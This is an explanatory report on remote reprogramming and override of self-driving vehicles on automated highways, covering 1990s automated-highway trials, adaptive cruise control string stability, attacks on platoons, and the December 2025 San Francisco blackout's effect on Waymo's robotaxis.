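# Remote reprogramming and emergency override of vehicles on an automated highway

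## What is a fully automated highway, and what can be changed from afar?

A fully automated highway is a road on which every vehicle drives itself. Computers use sensors to steer, brake and accelerate, and the people on board are passengers until their vehicle exits the highway. Engineers have worked on the idea since the 1950s, mostly because automated vehicles could keep shorter gaps than human drivers do, which would fit more traffic into the same lanes, and because computers do not get drunk, tired or distracted. No public highway is yet limited to automated vehicles, so the evidence about automated highways comes from demonstrations, test tracks, and the partly automated cars and driverless taxis that share ordinary roads with human drivers.

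Vehicles on such a road would be partly controlled from outside. A self-driving car's behaviour depends on its software, and most new cars have a mobile-data connection, so whoever can send software or commands over that connection can change how the car drives. If a bad change affects a car on an ordinary road, other drivers can still brake, but on a fully automated highway the change might reach every vehicle in the lane at once.

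### The automated highway of the 1990s

*Automated Highways And The Free Agent Demonstration* (Thorpe, Jochem and Pomerleau, 1997) dates serious research on automated highways to the late 1950s, when General Motors built a car that followed a cable buried in the road. The most ambitious attempt began in 1991, when the US Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to develop a prototype automated highway and vehicle, with a first automated road or test track running by 1997. The department gave the job to a consortium of nine organisations, including General Motors, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California at Berkeley. The longer-term aim, according to the trade magazine *Government Technology*, was to have automated highways in public use by 2020.

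The Transportation Research Board's *National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998) describes how the consortium sorted its candidate designs by how much help the vehicles needed from each other and from the road. At one end, each car relied on its own sensors and mixed with manual traffic. This required no new lanes, but the cars could not safely follow each other closely, so the road carried little more traffic than before. In a middle design, cars shared data by radio and coordinated their manoeuvres. At the other end, fences or barriers closed off dedicated lanes, equipment in the roadway helped to control the traffic, and the cars travelled in platoons, lines of vehicles that follow closely under automatic control. This last design had the largest gains in capacity but depended most on equipment outside the car.

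In August 1997 the consortium demonstrated its work. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Research & Technology Transporter* (1997), 26 vehicles ran seven scenarios on 12 km of Interstate 15 north of San Diego and logged nearly 20,000 km. Two of the scenarios were based on opposite views of the occupant's role.

Berkeley's team ran eight Buicks in a platoon with 6.5 metres between them. The cars steered by magnets set into the road, and the lead car radioed its state to the others 50 times a second. At 100 km/h, a car covers 6.5 metres in less than a quarter of a second, far too little time for a human to react. Berkeley's design therefore locked out the driver, who had to request control and wait until the car had left both the platoon and the dedicated lane. Carnegie Mellon's "free agents" kept a gap of about 1.5 seconds and treated automation much like cruise control, which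 the driver could override at any moment. The engineers there limited the force of the steering motors so that a person could overpower them.

The case for locking out the driver is that it could let a lane carry more vehicles. Thorpe and colleagues put the capacity of a manually driven lane at about 2,000 vehicles an hour, which at 100 km/h means one vehicle every 50 metres. If cars five metres long travel at the same speed in platoons of eight, with Berkeley's spacing between cars and 60 metres between platoons, each platoon and the gap behind it occupy 145.5 metres. That is about 18 metres per car, so the lane carries some 5,500 cars an hour. The 60 metres is an assumption, and merging would reduce the total, but this is roughly where the hope of doubling or tripling capacity came from. Short gaps also make the control software more critical, because it determines whether the effect of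 light braking fades or grows as it passes down the line (the fading is called string stability).

The cars worked, within limits. Carnegie Mellon's team had arranged its scenario to make lane changes easy, and Berkeley's team did not demonstrate obstacle detection with its platoon, reasoning that barriers and inspections would keep obstacles off the road. The demonstration showed that the parts could work together in favourable conditions on a road the organisers controlled.

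The programme ended after the department told the consortium in December 1997 that it would withdraw all funding by the following September. The department wanted products, such as collision warnings, that could reach drivers sooner. The Transportation Research Board agreed with the decision. Its committee thought seven years was too short to choose a national design, and it disliked a structure in which the same body had to promote automated highways and judge them objectively. The board also noted in its summary that a motorway delivering far more cars into a city centre would need somewhere to put them, and the local streets were already full.

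Platooning continued in trucking and research after the programme ended. In 2012 the European project SARTRE drove three cars behind a lead truck near Barcelona at up to 90 km/h, with gaps of no more than six metres. In 2016 six truck makers sent platoons across Europe to the Netherlands. In 2021 Japan ran trucks on part of the Shin-Tomei Expressway with nobody in the driving seat of the following vehicles, though staff sat on the passenger side.

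### What drives on highways now

Engineers usually describe automation by level, from 0 to 5, and the levels differ mainly in what a person must still do. *Road Transport Automation as a Public–Private Enterprise*, a 2015 white paper by Shladover and Bishop, gives the standard account. Adaptive cruise control (ACC), which adjusts speed to keep a set gap to the vehicle ahead, is Level 1 when it works alone. Level 2 adds steering, and the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3 the driver may look away but has to take over within a few seconds when the system reaches its limits. Level 4 needs no driver as long as the car stays within stated conditions, such as certain roads or weather. Level 5 would have no such limits.

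An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task within its stated conditions, and the term covers Level 3 and above. A fully automated highway needs at least Level 4, because Level 3 still relies on a person in the seat to take over.

Shladover and Bishop expected Level 4 cars on motorways between 2020 and 2025, perhaps at first in lanes restricted to suitably equipped vehicles, which they likened to the 1990s concept. They also recognised that road operators have little reason to set lanes aside until such cars are on sale, and that without the lanes, carmakers have little reason to design cars for them.

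Drivers got a mixture of different levels of automation. In China, 70 percent of new passenger cars in 2026 have Level 2 assistance, up from 64 percent in the first three quarters of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), and Level 3 has moved from closed-road testing into commercial use. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Automated taxis also operate commercially in Shanghai, which had opened about 5,239 km of road to automated-driving tests by the end of 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai strengthens intelligent connected vehicle development* (2026). These vehicles share the road with ordinary traffic. Draft rules from Xiamen's industry bureau, *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）（征求意见稿）* (2026), define test roads, including expressways, as roads that ordinary motor vehicles use.

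China has gone furthest in setting out a goal. A plan that nine government departments issued in September 2026 calls for highly automated driving on expressways, urban express roads and some other urban roads by 2030. 凤凰网's *工信部等九部门印发《智能网联新能源汽车产业发展“十五五”规划》* (2026), a news site's reprint of the plan, includes the supporting equipment: sensors and small computers at important junctions and road sections, cloud control platforms that work across regions, and traffic-control information sent into the car. Human drivers could still use such an expressway, so the goal falls short of a fully automated highway. But it revives the part of the 1990s design in which road equipment helps with the driving.

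### One braking command, from camera to brake pad

Suppose a car with an ADS is travelling at 100 km/h and the traffic ahead has stopped. Cameras, radar and, on some cars, a laser scanner detect the stationary vehicles. The driving computer combines the sensor readings to estimate where everything is and how fast it is moving, predicts the next few seconds, and calculates how hard to brake. It then requests that deceleration over the car's internal network.

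The request goes to an electronic control unit (ECU), one of the many small computers that each control a function such as steering, the motor or the brakes. The brake ECU checks the request against its own limits, divides the work between the friction brakes and (in an electric car) the motor, and keeps the wheels from locking. Pressure rises in the brake lines and the pads press against the discs. ACC uses mostly the same final steps, but the driver remains responsible for the driving task as a whole.

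None of this needs an outside connection, but the car also has a cellular modem that links it to the manufacturer's servers, which store data from the car and send it software and commands. On roads equipped for it, roadside units can also send warnings, speed limits or the state of a traffic light. Carmakers commonly put a gateway, a computer that filters messages, between the modem and the networks that carry driving commands. That filtering is very important because the CAN bus, the classic in-car network, delivers each message to every unit on the line, and the basic message carries no proof of who sent it.

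Carnegie Mellon's 1997 cars already had most of this chain, in cruder form. The computer worked the throttle through the factory cruise control, while General Motors supplied special brake and steering actuators. The engineers also fitted a separate safety board that checked for a regular signal from the computers, excessive sideways acceleration and a press on an emergency switch, and could cut power to every actuator. Because a remote command can do only what the last links in the chain will carry out, an independent check at that point protects against a bad command from any source.

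### Four remote powers

"Remote control" of a car can mean at least four things, and they call for different safeguards.

The deepest kind of remote change is replacing a vehicle's software. In an over-the-air update, a vehicle receives new software or settings by radio and installs them without a workshop visit. For example, a manufacturer might send parked cars a new brake-control program overnight that changes their stopping distance but not how the pedal feels. The update lasts until someone replaces it, and the owner may have no practical way of knowing what it contained.

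Changing a setting alters a value that the program reads, but not the program itself. A taxi operator that expects heavy rain might lower its fleet's top speed from 110 to 80 km/h for the afternoon. Such changes are mostly routine, but the gap to the car ahead is also a setting, and the San Diego teams' choices of gap determined whether a human could intervene at all.

A driving instruction concerns what one vehicle should do now. For example, when a driverless taxi stops behind a delivery van, a person in a control room might mark a path around it. This is remote assistance if the taxi still steers and brakes itself, and remote driving if the person steers, brakes and accelerates directly. A Chongqing law in force since November 2026 expressly includes remote takeover by a safety officer through a cloud platform, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a running list on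 NewlyPossible.org. Instructions can also come from the road authority. During the San Diego demonstration, one of the Carnegie Mellon cars sped up from 50 to 55 mph on a simulated order from a traffic management centre. The order was simulated because no real centre existed to send one.

Disabling a vehicle means preventing it from moving. For example, when an owner reports a theft, a service centre can block the next start of the engine. This is simple for a parked car, but cutting the power at highway speed would create a new hazard. A moving vehicle instead needs to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state, usually a stop, that it seeks when it cannot continue.

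The four powers overlap. A maximum speed of zero is formally a setting, but it immobilises the car. New software can contain new settings or change which instructions the car will accept from then on, so whoever controls updates can gain the other three powers. The powers also differ in how many vehicles they can affect at once. A person guiding one taxi around a van can cause one crash, whereas a faulty update can put the same fault into every car that installs it. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when many vehicles fail together because they share software, a service or a key.

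### An early warning

Peter Neumann, an American computer scientist who spent decades documenting computer failures, brought together many of these concerns in a 2016 column in *Communications of the ACM*. The column covers aircraft, cars, household devices and cloud computing, with a short section on automated highways. Neumann mainly argues that safety depends on the whole system. Even when each part works as designed, the combination may still fail, because joining subsystems produces behaviour that nobody planned. An automated highway joins many subsystems, including vehicles that coordinate with their neighbours, roadside sensors, and central monitoring to deal with crashes, storms, flat tyres and empty batteries. Older cars would have to either mix with the automated traffic or keep to the back roads.

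Neumann compares this with aviation and finds the road harder in some respects. An aircraft's systems mostly need to detect that an object is there, while a car has to recognise what the object is against a confusing background. The time to respond is typically minutes in the air but can be a fraction of a second on the road.

The column describes demand for remote upgrades as inevitable, since operators will want to repair security holes quickly and add new functions. To be useful, the repair channel has to reach deep into the vehicle, which also makes it the channel an attacker would most like to have. Neumann proposes reducing how much any one component has to be trusted, using hardware that enforces fine-grained limits on access and software divided into compartments, so that a break-in at one point does not give access to the rest.

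Neumann raised police access in connection with liability. If highway patrols insisted on backdoors that let them stop or redirect cars, Neumann warned, using one might cause a crash, and someone other than the police might take over a remotely controllable vehicle. More broadly, Neumann thought a system open to official surveillance but closed to everyone else was nearly a contradiction in terms, because protecting the official access would take much better security than anyone had.

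The column argues from experience, presents no measurements of its own, and gets one number badly wrong. Discussing a fatal Tesla crash of May 2016, it calls one death in "a reported million miles" far better than human driving. American traffic kills roughly one person per hundred million miles, so that rate would be about a hundred times worse. Tesla's own figure at the time was about 130 million miles, which makes the comparison inconclusive. The error undermines the column's optimism about crash rates but not its case about remote access, which depends on how the systems connect.

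## How does one car's control software affect the traffic behind it?

Neumann's point that connected systems produce behaviour nobody planned applies even to a single lane of cars. Each car only has to keep a sensible distance from the car in front, and may do so safely and comfortably, but the lane can still jam if small changes of speed grow as they pass from car to car.

When people drive in a line of traffic, small fluctuations in speed can grow into a jam as each driver reacts to the car ahead. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) describes a 2008 experiment in which 22 people drove around a circular track at an even spacing, and a jam formed although nothing blocked the road. *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (2025) reports that on motorways these stop-and-go waves move backwards through the traffic at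 10 to 20 km/h, and that some persist for 50 km. They waste fuel and raise the risk of crashes. Automation could remove the waves or make them worse, depending on a few numbers in the control software that someone could change remotely.

### A simple rule for following

Engineers often describe ACC with a rule that has two parts:

acceleration = k1 · (gap − s0 − h·v) + k2 · (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

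Here v is the car's own speed, s0 is the gap it keeps at a standstill, and h is the time headway, the gap measured in seconds of travel at the current speed. The car's desired gap is s0 + h·v, which grows with speed. The gains k1 and k2 set how strongly the car reacts to a wrong gap and to a difference in speed.

For example, take a car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) with a standstill gap of 2 metres, a headway of 1.5 seconds, k1 = 0.1 and k2 = 0.7. Its desired gap is 47 metres. If the actual gap is 5 metres too short, the first part of the rule produces braking of 0.5 m/s². If the car ahead is also 2 m/s slower, the second part adds 1.4 m/s², for a total of 1.9 m/s², which is gentle braking.

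### When a disturbance grows

Suppose the car ahead slows from 30 to 28 m/s and stays there. At the lower speed, the follower's desired gap is 3 metres shorter (1.5 seconds times 2 m/s). The follower closes in on the car ahead until it has also slowed to 28 m/s. If it closes in by no more than 3 metres, it can settle at 28 m/s without going slower. If it closes in further, it has to drop below 28 m/s to restore the gap, and the next car faces a bigger slowdown than the first follower did.

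To get an exact condition, let the speed of the car ahead rise and fall slightly in a regular rhythm, and write ω for the frequency (2π divided by the time that one cycle takes). The follower's speed then rises and falls in the same rhythm. Substituting this motion into the rule gives the ratio G between the follower's swing and the swing of the car ahead:

G² = (k1² + k2²·ω²) / ((k1 − ω²)² + (k1·h + k2)²·ω²)

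The disturbance grows if G is greater than 1, so string stability requires the top of the fraction never to exceed the bottom. Multiplying out, cancelling the terms that appear on both sides and dividing by ω² leaves:

ω² + k1²·h² + 2·k1·k2·h − 2·k1 ≥ 0

Because ω² is always positive, slow swings are the hardest to damp, and a lane that damps very slow ones damps them all. Dropping ω² and dividing by k1 gives the condition for string stability:

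k1·h² + 2·k2·h ≥ 2

Korbmacher and colleagues give a more general condition that reduces to the same expression for this rule. Disturbances fade if the time headway is long enough for the strength of the car's reactions, so a car that reacts gently to speed differences needs a longer headway than one that reacts strongly. If each car keeps a fixed distance at every speed, the time headway is zero, so the left side is zero and no choice of gains will make disturbances fade.

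### Changing the headway remotely

Suppose every car in a lane has the gains and the 1.5-second headway from the example. The sum is 0.1 × 1.5² + 2 × 0.7 × 1.5 = 2.325, which is above 2, so disturbances shrink. If the operator then sends every car a headway of 1.0 second, the sum falls to 1.5 and disturbances can grow.

The worst disturbance is a slow one, with a cycle of about 47 seconds, and each car makes it about 1.6 percent larger. It grows about 2.2-fold over 50 cars, which fill less than 2 km of the lane, and about 22-fold over 200 cars. A barely noticeable speed variation of 1 km/h would therefore become one of 22 km/h after 200 cars. At the old headway, the same disturbance would have shrunk to about a third of its size over 50 cars.

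The operator would have a good reason to shorten the headway from 1.5 seconds to 1.0 second, since this would raise the lane's capacity by 40 percent without new construction. Allowing 7 metres for the length of a car and its standstill gap, each car at 30 m/s takes up 52 metres of road at the longer headway and 37 metres at the shorter one, so capacity rises from about 2,080 to 2,920 vehicles an hour. Some of that increase is available without instability, because these controller gains satisfy the stability condition down to a headway of about 1.3 seconds, or roughly 2,340 vehicles an hour.

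The limit is tighter in practice because the condition assumes that cars react instantly. If the readings of the car ahead arrived 0.2 seconds late, even the 1.5-second headway would be slightly too short for stability. Raising k2 to 0.95 would make the 1.0-second headway stable in theory, but the cars would brake and accelerate more sharply, and the same delay would again eliminate the stability margin.

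A test on one car would probably miss the problem, because its passengers would not notice a disturbance that grew by 1.6 percent. An engineer who first released the change to a few scattered cars would not notice it either. The growth becomes obvious only when many cars with the new setting follow each other, which could be normal on a fully automated highway.

### What commercial cruise control does

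Carmakers do not publish their ACC software, so researchers have to infer its behaviour from road tests. *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of seven 2018 models from two makes. A lead car drove set speed patterns while the test car followed it under ACC, for more than 1,200 miles in total. The researchers then found the values of k1, k2 and h, plus a sensor delay, that best reproduced each car's behaviour.

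All seven cars were string unstable at both their shortest and longest gap settings. In the condition above, their fitted values give sums between about 0.30 and 0.89, when stability needs at least 2, and the delays reduce stability further. The longest gap setting raised the sum for every car, as the formula predicts, but carmakers had combined it with reactions too weak for the lane to be stable.

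Gunter and colleagues then checked the result by having seven identical cars follow a lead car at 50 mph, with their ACC at the shortest setting. The lead car slowed by 6 mph, and each follower slowed more than the one before. By the last car, the dip had grown to 25 mph. That car fell below the minimum speed for its ACC, which switched off and returned control to the driver. The dip grew by about 23 percent per car, far faster than in the example above. It also grew faster than the fitted model had predicted, so the model probably understates the instability of the real cars.

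The test covered only two makes and did not compare the cars with human drivers, who also amplify disturbances and might do worse. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) had earlier found that a 2015 electric car was also string unstable, though in the paper's model, moderately long lines of such cars could still damp some disturbances.

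Other teams have mostly found the same thing. Korbmacher and colleagues review tests of five cars in Sweden, whose ACC took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to respond, and ten cars in Hungary, all showing string instability. In another test, seven cars drove almost 500 km on public roads, and lines of more than three or four became too unstable to be safe. In one collection of test data, however, cars with longer gap settings did damp disturbances. The review concludes that current commercial systems are not string stable, and attributes this to carmakers' preference for a smooth, comfortable ride, which makes the cars slow to respond. Its newest tests of factory systems date from 2021, and carmakers may have changed their software since.

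These results show that a car can be comfortable, pass its maker's tests and sell in large numbers while making the traffic behind it worse. Rules for an automated highway would therefore need to set requirements for a line of cars as well as for each car alone. The results do not mean that every driverless car has this problem.

### A hundred cars near Nashville

The same mechanism can also improve traffic. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) points out that an automated car influences all the vehicles behind it, including those with human drivers, even if it responds only to the car ahead. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), Stern, Cui and colleagues let 21 or 22 cars form a stop-and-go wave on a 260-metre circular track, then damped it by controlling the speed of just one car.

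The largest test on a public road took place in November 2022, when a consortium of universities and carmakers called CIRCLES put 100 modified cars into the morning rush on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with two layers. A central server collected speeds from the test cars every second and from a commercial traffic service every minute. The commercial data was about three minutes old, so the server first had to estimate current traffic conditions. It then calculated a target speed for each stretch of road, and the cars fetched these targets over the cellular network. The server gave the cars much earlier notice of a jam than their own radar, which could detect a vehicle only 80 to 100 metres ahead.

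A small computer in each car used the target speed and sensor readings to calculate what to request. One version of its software had learned by trial and error to smooth traffic, in a simulator that used recordings of drives on the same highway.

Most of the cars kept their factory adaptive cruise control. In the 97 Nissans, the computer could not send commands over the car's internal network, so a circuit imitated presses of the cruise-control buttons, and the factory system still did the following and braking. In the Toyotas, the computer requested acceleration directly. This meant ignoring the factory system's commands, including those from its safety functions, so the team had to write its own protection against rear-end collisions.

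The team hired more than 150 drivers, who switched the experimental control on and off like ordinary cruise control and could override the server's target by driving themselves. Away from the highway, the system reverted to the factory adaptive cruise control.

Nice, Bunting and colleagues (2023) explain in *Enabling Mixed Autonomy Traffic Control* that staff at headquarters could disable the experimental control in any car while it was on the road. If a car lost its connection or its control program crashed, the car returned to factory control automatically. Each car checked for new software whenever it started, and staff could give different cars different versions. The team deployed tens of versions in five days, sometimes using data from one morning to choose the software for the next, and checked each car's version before letting it leave. The team relied on having the cars close at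 hand, and Nice and colleagues acknowledge that a longer trial would need better protection against tampering.

The effect on traffic is harder to establish. The cars covered 22,752 miles, but at most 58 were using the experimental control in inbound traffic at once. On the last day, the test cars made up about 2 to 2.7 percent of the traffic. Lee and colleagues did not expect so few cars to eliminate the waves, and roadside cameras showed that some waves remained.

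Some observations hint that the control helped. Drivers had it engaged 38 percent of the time on 16 November and 78 percent the next day, after they became more comfortable with it and communication improved. On the 16th, one wave weakened as two cars with the control active passed through it, grew as four inactive cars did, and weakened again at the next active ones. A patch of high fuel use that morning also coincided with a group of inactive cars. But these are selected moments on two days with different traffic, and drivers might have switched the system off because the traffic was already bad.

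Other publications on the experiment are more positive. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single car in one of the four lanes reduced the swings in speed around it. The Berkeley researchers estimated energy savings of 15 to 20 percent around the controlled cars, according to *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025). That estimate doesn't cover the whole road or establish how much a permanent fleet would save. The experiment is better evidence that remote coordination of ordinary cars is practical. The added equipment cost less than 3 percent of a car's retail price.

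### What radio links between cars add

A car with only radar or cameras can't react until the car ahead has begun to slow down. With a radio link, the car ahead can report that it is braking as soon as it starts, and engineers call the result cooperative ACC. The following rule shows why this helps. Suppose each car also copies a fraction c of the acceleration that the car ahead reports. Repeating the derivation, with c between 0 and 1 and no delay, changes the condition to:

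k1·h² + 2·k2·h ≥ 2·(1 − c)

If c is 0.5, the cars need a sum of only 1. The example's 1.0-second headway has a sum of 1.5, so it becomes stable. If c is 1, its maximum, even a fixed following distance could work, which is why Berkeley's tightly spaced 1997 platoon depended on radio.

In a road test described by Korbmacher and colleagues, the same four cars were string unstable under ordinary ACC and stable under cooperative ACC. In another, radio links allowed a headway of 0.6 seconds, compared with 1.1 to 2.2 seconds for typical ACC. Even cooperative ACC has a minimum stable headway. *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026) reports simulations in which disturbances grew at a headway of 0.2 seconds, while headways above 0.4 seconds were stable.

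Capacity would increase greatly if every car had a radio. *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review, cites an estimate of about 4,000 vehicles an hour per lane for traffic in which every car is cooperative. Ordinary ACC would make little difference, because drivers choose gaps that are too long.

But cooperative cars lose their margin when the radio fails. In the example, c drops to zero, the required sum returns to 2, and a stable lane becomes unstable at its current spacing. Gérard Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute Inria, thinks the industry has not taken this seriously enough. In *Cyberphysical Constructs and Concepts for Fully Automated Networked Vehicles* (2019), he objects that the standard radio systems guarantee no maximum delay and have no proof of safety in the worst case. They can even reduce the safety that a car's own sensors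 provide, by exposing the car to attacks. Le Lann was proposing an alternative design, so his assessment is not neutral. Still, successful trials with a few cars do not answer his objection, because they show only how the radio performs in good conditions, and the shortest gaps are unsafe unless it also works in bad conditions.

### One altered car in a platoon

Suppose a faulty update or an attacker changes the gains in one car of a platoon. If each car responds only to the car ahead, the change affects only the altered car and those behind it. Stable cars behind it gradually reduce the disturbance, so the cars immediately behind the altered car are in the most danger. In the example with a 1.5-second headway, each normal car shrinks the 47-second disturbance by about 2.3 percent. If the altered car makes that disturbance 50 percent larger, it takes about 18 normal cars to bring it back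 to its original size.

Some platoons are more exposed because each car also responds to the car behind it, so disturbances can travel forwards as well. Dadras, Gerdes and Sharma (2015), in *Vehicular Platooning in an Adversarial Environment*, analysed a platoon of this kind and found that one malicious car could destabilise it from any position. The attacker changes the car's control gains and speeds up and slows down in a rhythm that the other cars' reactions reinforce. Although the other cars are working as designed, their oscillations grow until they may collide.

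*Secure Event-Triggered Control for Vehicle Platooning in the Presence of Modification Attacks* (2023) reaches a milder conclusion. In its model, the platoon becomes unstable if the gains of all the cars leave the safe range, but it may remain stable if only one or a few do. The two results are compatible because Dadras and colleagues considered an attacker who chose the gains and movements to do the most harm. Both results come from mathematical analysis, and real cars have emergency braking and acceleration limits that could change the outcome. Even under the milder result, a faulty remote update could make the platoon unstable, because it can change every car's gains at once.

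One defence against false messages is to leave out the link to the car behind. *Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection* (2024) takes this approach, which slightly worsens performance but gives stronger safety guarantees. *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation* (2017) instead proposes a cap on the acceleration that the radio-based part of the controller can command, so that false messages cannot push the platoon into an unsafe state.

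Cars can also try to detect an attack, for instance by comparing a neighbour's radio reports with their own radar readings. If the two disagree, a car can stop using the radio and rely on its sensors. *A Communication Security Game on Switched Systems for Autonomous Vehicle Platoons* (2021) studies this kind of switching. It assumes that detection will sometimes be wrong and derives limits on the gains so that the switching does not itself destabilise the platoon. However, comparing radio with radar can only detect false messages. A car with altered gains may report its movements truthfully, in which case the radio and radar agree and the fault shows only in how the car drives.

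A wider gap helps whether the cause is an attack, a bad update or a lost radio link, because it makes the following cars more stable and gives them more time to brake. In the example, going back from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds reduces the lane's capacity by about 840 vehicles an hour. Widening the gap also takes time. Each car at 30 m/s needs another 15 metres, so the last of 50 followers has to drop back by 750 metres, which means slowing a dense lane just when it is least able to absorb a disturbance.

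## What does the system depend on, and what happens when that fails?

Vehicles on an automated highway would rely on many outside services, including radio links between cars, mobile networks, company servers, satellites, maps, security certificates, grid electricity and people in control rooms. A car can do without some of these for weeks, but losing others has stopped whole groups of cars in traffic within minutes.

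### What a car gets from outside

A car and its operator communicate almost entirely over a mobile network. Without it, the car gets no updates, traffic warnings or remote help, though its sensors, computer and brakes keep working. Tunnels and rural gaps in coverage are common enough that any usable automated driving system has to handle a temporary loss of connection. A failure of the operator's cloud servers looks the same from inside one car, because messages go unanswered either way, but it can cut off a whole fleet, whereas a failed phone mast affects only the cars near it.

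Satellites supply position and time. When a car loses their signal, it can estimate its movement from its wheels and motion sensors, but the errors add up. An error of 1 percent of the distance travelled comes to 10 metres after a kilometre, or about three lane widths. The car therefore has to correct its estimate by matching lane markings and landmarks to a stored map. Cars that share their positions by radio also need accurate time, because they send each position with the time at which it was correct. At 30 m/s, a clock that is wrong by 0.1 seconds misplaces a car by 3 metres, nearly half the gap between cars in Berkeley's 1997 platoon.

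Losing the map service does no immediate harm because each car keeps a copy on board, but that copy goes out of date as roadworks move the lanes. A wrong map can be worse than an old one, because every car that downloads it gets the same mistake. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, suspended its robotaxis in August 2024 because of a map fault, according to *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (FintecDaily, 2026).

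Security certificates are digital documents that a car or server uses to prove its identity. They expire on a set date, which limits how long a stolen one can be used. If the authority that issues them goes offline, cars can use the certificates they already hold until those expire. After that, other cars ignore their radio messages and servers may refuse to connect. If someone forgets to renew a certificate that a whole fleet relies on, every car could lose its connection at once, even if none of the cars is faulty.

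An electric car runs on its own battery, but traffic signals, phone masts, roadside sensors and charging depots all draw on the grid, so one power cut can disable several of them at once. It can also increase the demand for remote staff, who help with situations that an automated driving system (ADS) cannot resolve alone, while making those staff harder to reach.

The system depends on carmakers staying in business and in the country, and this dependency is the slowest to fail. Fisker, an American maker of electric cars, filed for bankruptcy in June 2024. Its cars still drove, but owners lost their normal source of updates and parts and had to organise their own support. A leasing company that had agreed to buy the unsold stock then objected in court, because Fisker had told it that the cars' data could not move to a server outside Fisker's control. In late 2025, hundreds of Porsches in Russia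 would not start, more than three years after Porsche had stopped supplying the country. A large dealer group blamed the factory-fitted alarm, which had lost its satellite connection, but it remained unclear why the connection failed. Cars often last 15 years or more, so a highway operator would need a rule for cars whose makers have closed or left the country.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its driverless taxis drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

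Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles halt and take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits at the junction for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller. The checks caused no notable trouble in the first few hours of the blackout. However, from about 3 pm Waymo was already calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power.

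At about 5 pm, the requests rose far above the usual volume. Agents fell behind, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for them. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) recounts that at 5:46 pm the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire. Waymo suspended the service nine minutes later. It directed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

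Most crossings went well. According to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The filing also counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, including stops with ordinary causes such as congestion. Both SFCTA (the county's transportation authority) and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many as Waymo had there. After over 96 percent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve roughly 60 cars, two of which were moved by firefighters or other emergency workers.

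Even so, the stops seriously harmed the emergency response. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the blackout. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The same surge had overwhelmed both the people who help the cars and the hotline for reporting cars that were in the way.

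Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Some cars may therefore have had no contact with an agent. But Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests, which suggests that the connection mostly held.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on automated driving, also noticed that some robotaxis in the pictures from that evening were blocking others. An agent who answers the third car in a line cannot get it moving until the first two have moved. Smith thinks this is hard to fix if the operator treats each car as independent. He speculates that the industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, and that a car may sometimes reject every suggestion an agent makes. The second possibility has some support, because San Francisco's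 fire department told the city's supervisors that remote operators sometimes cannot move a stalled car, so firefighters have to do it.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they started having trouble. The 7,000 crossings and the roughly one-hour gap between the surge and the suspension support his view. But the cars' software controlled when they asked for confirmation and kept them at the junction until they received an answer. Those rules worked for a small fleet on a normal day, and nobody had changed them as the fleet grew.

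Waymo responded by sending its whole fleet an update that gives cars information about power cuts in their area, so that they cross dark junctions with fewer checks. Staff can now mark a blackout area, and an alert warns them when questions about dark signals suddenly increase. The company also told the supervisors that it had trained more hotline staff and begun to rank problems by urgency, but would not say how many people it had added.

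### Eight hundred cars and twelve agents

An invented example shows how fast a backlog can form. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and 12 remote agents, and each agent takes 30 seconds to handle a request. Together the agents can clear 1,440 requests an hour. On a normal day each car sends one request an hour, so the agents are busy a little over half the time. In a blackout each car sends ten an hour, or 8,000 in total, and the backlog grows by 6,560 requests every hour.

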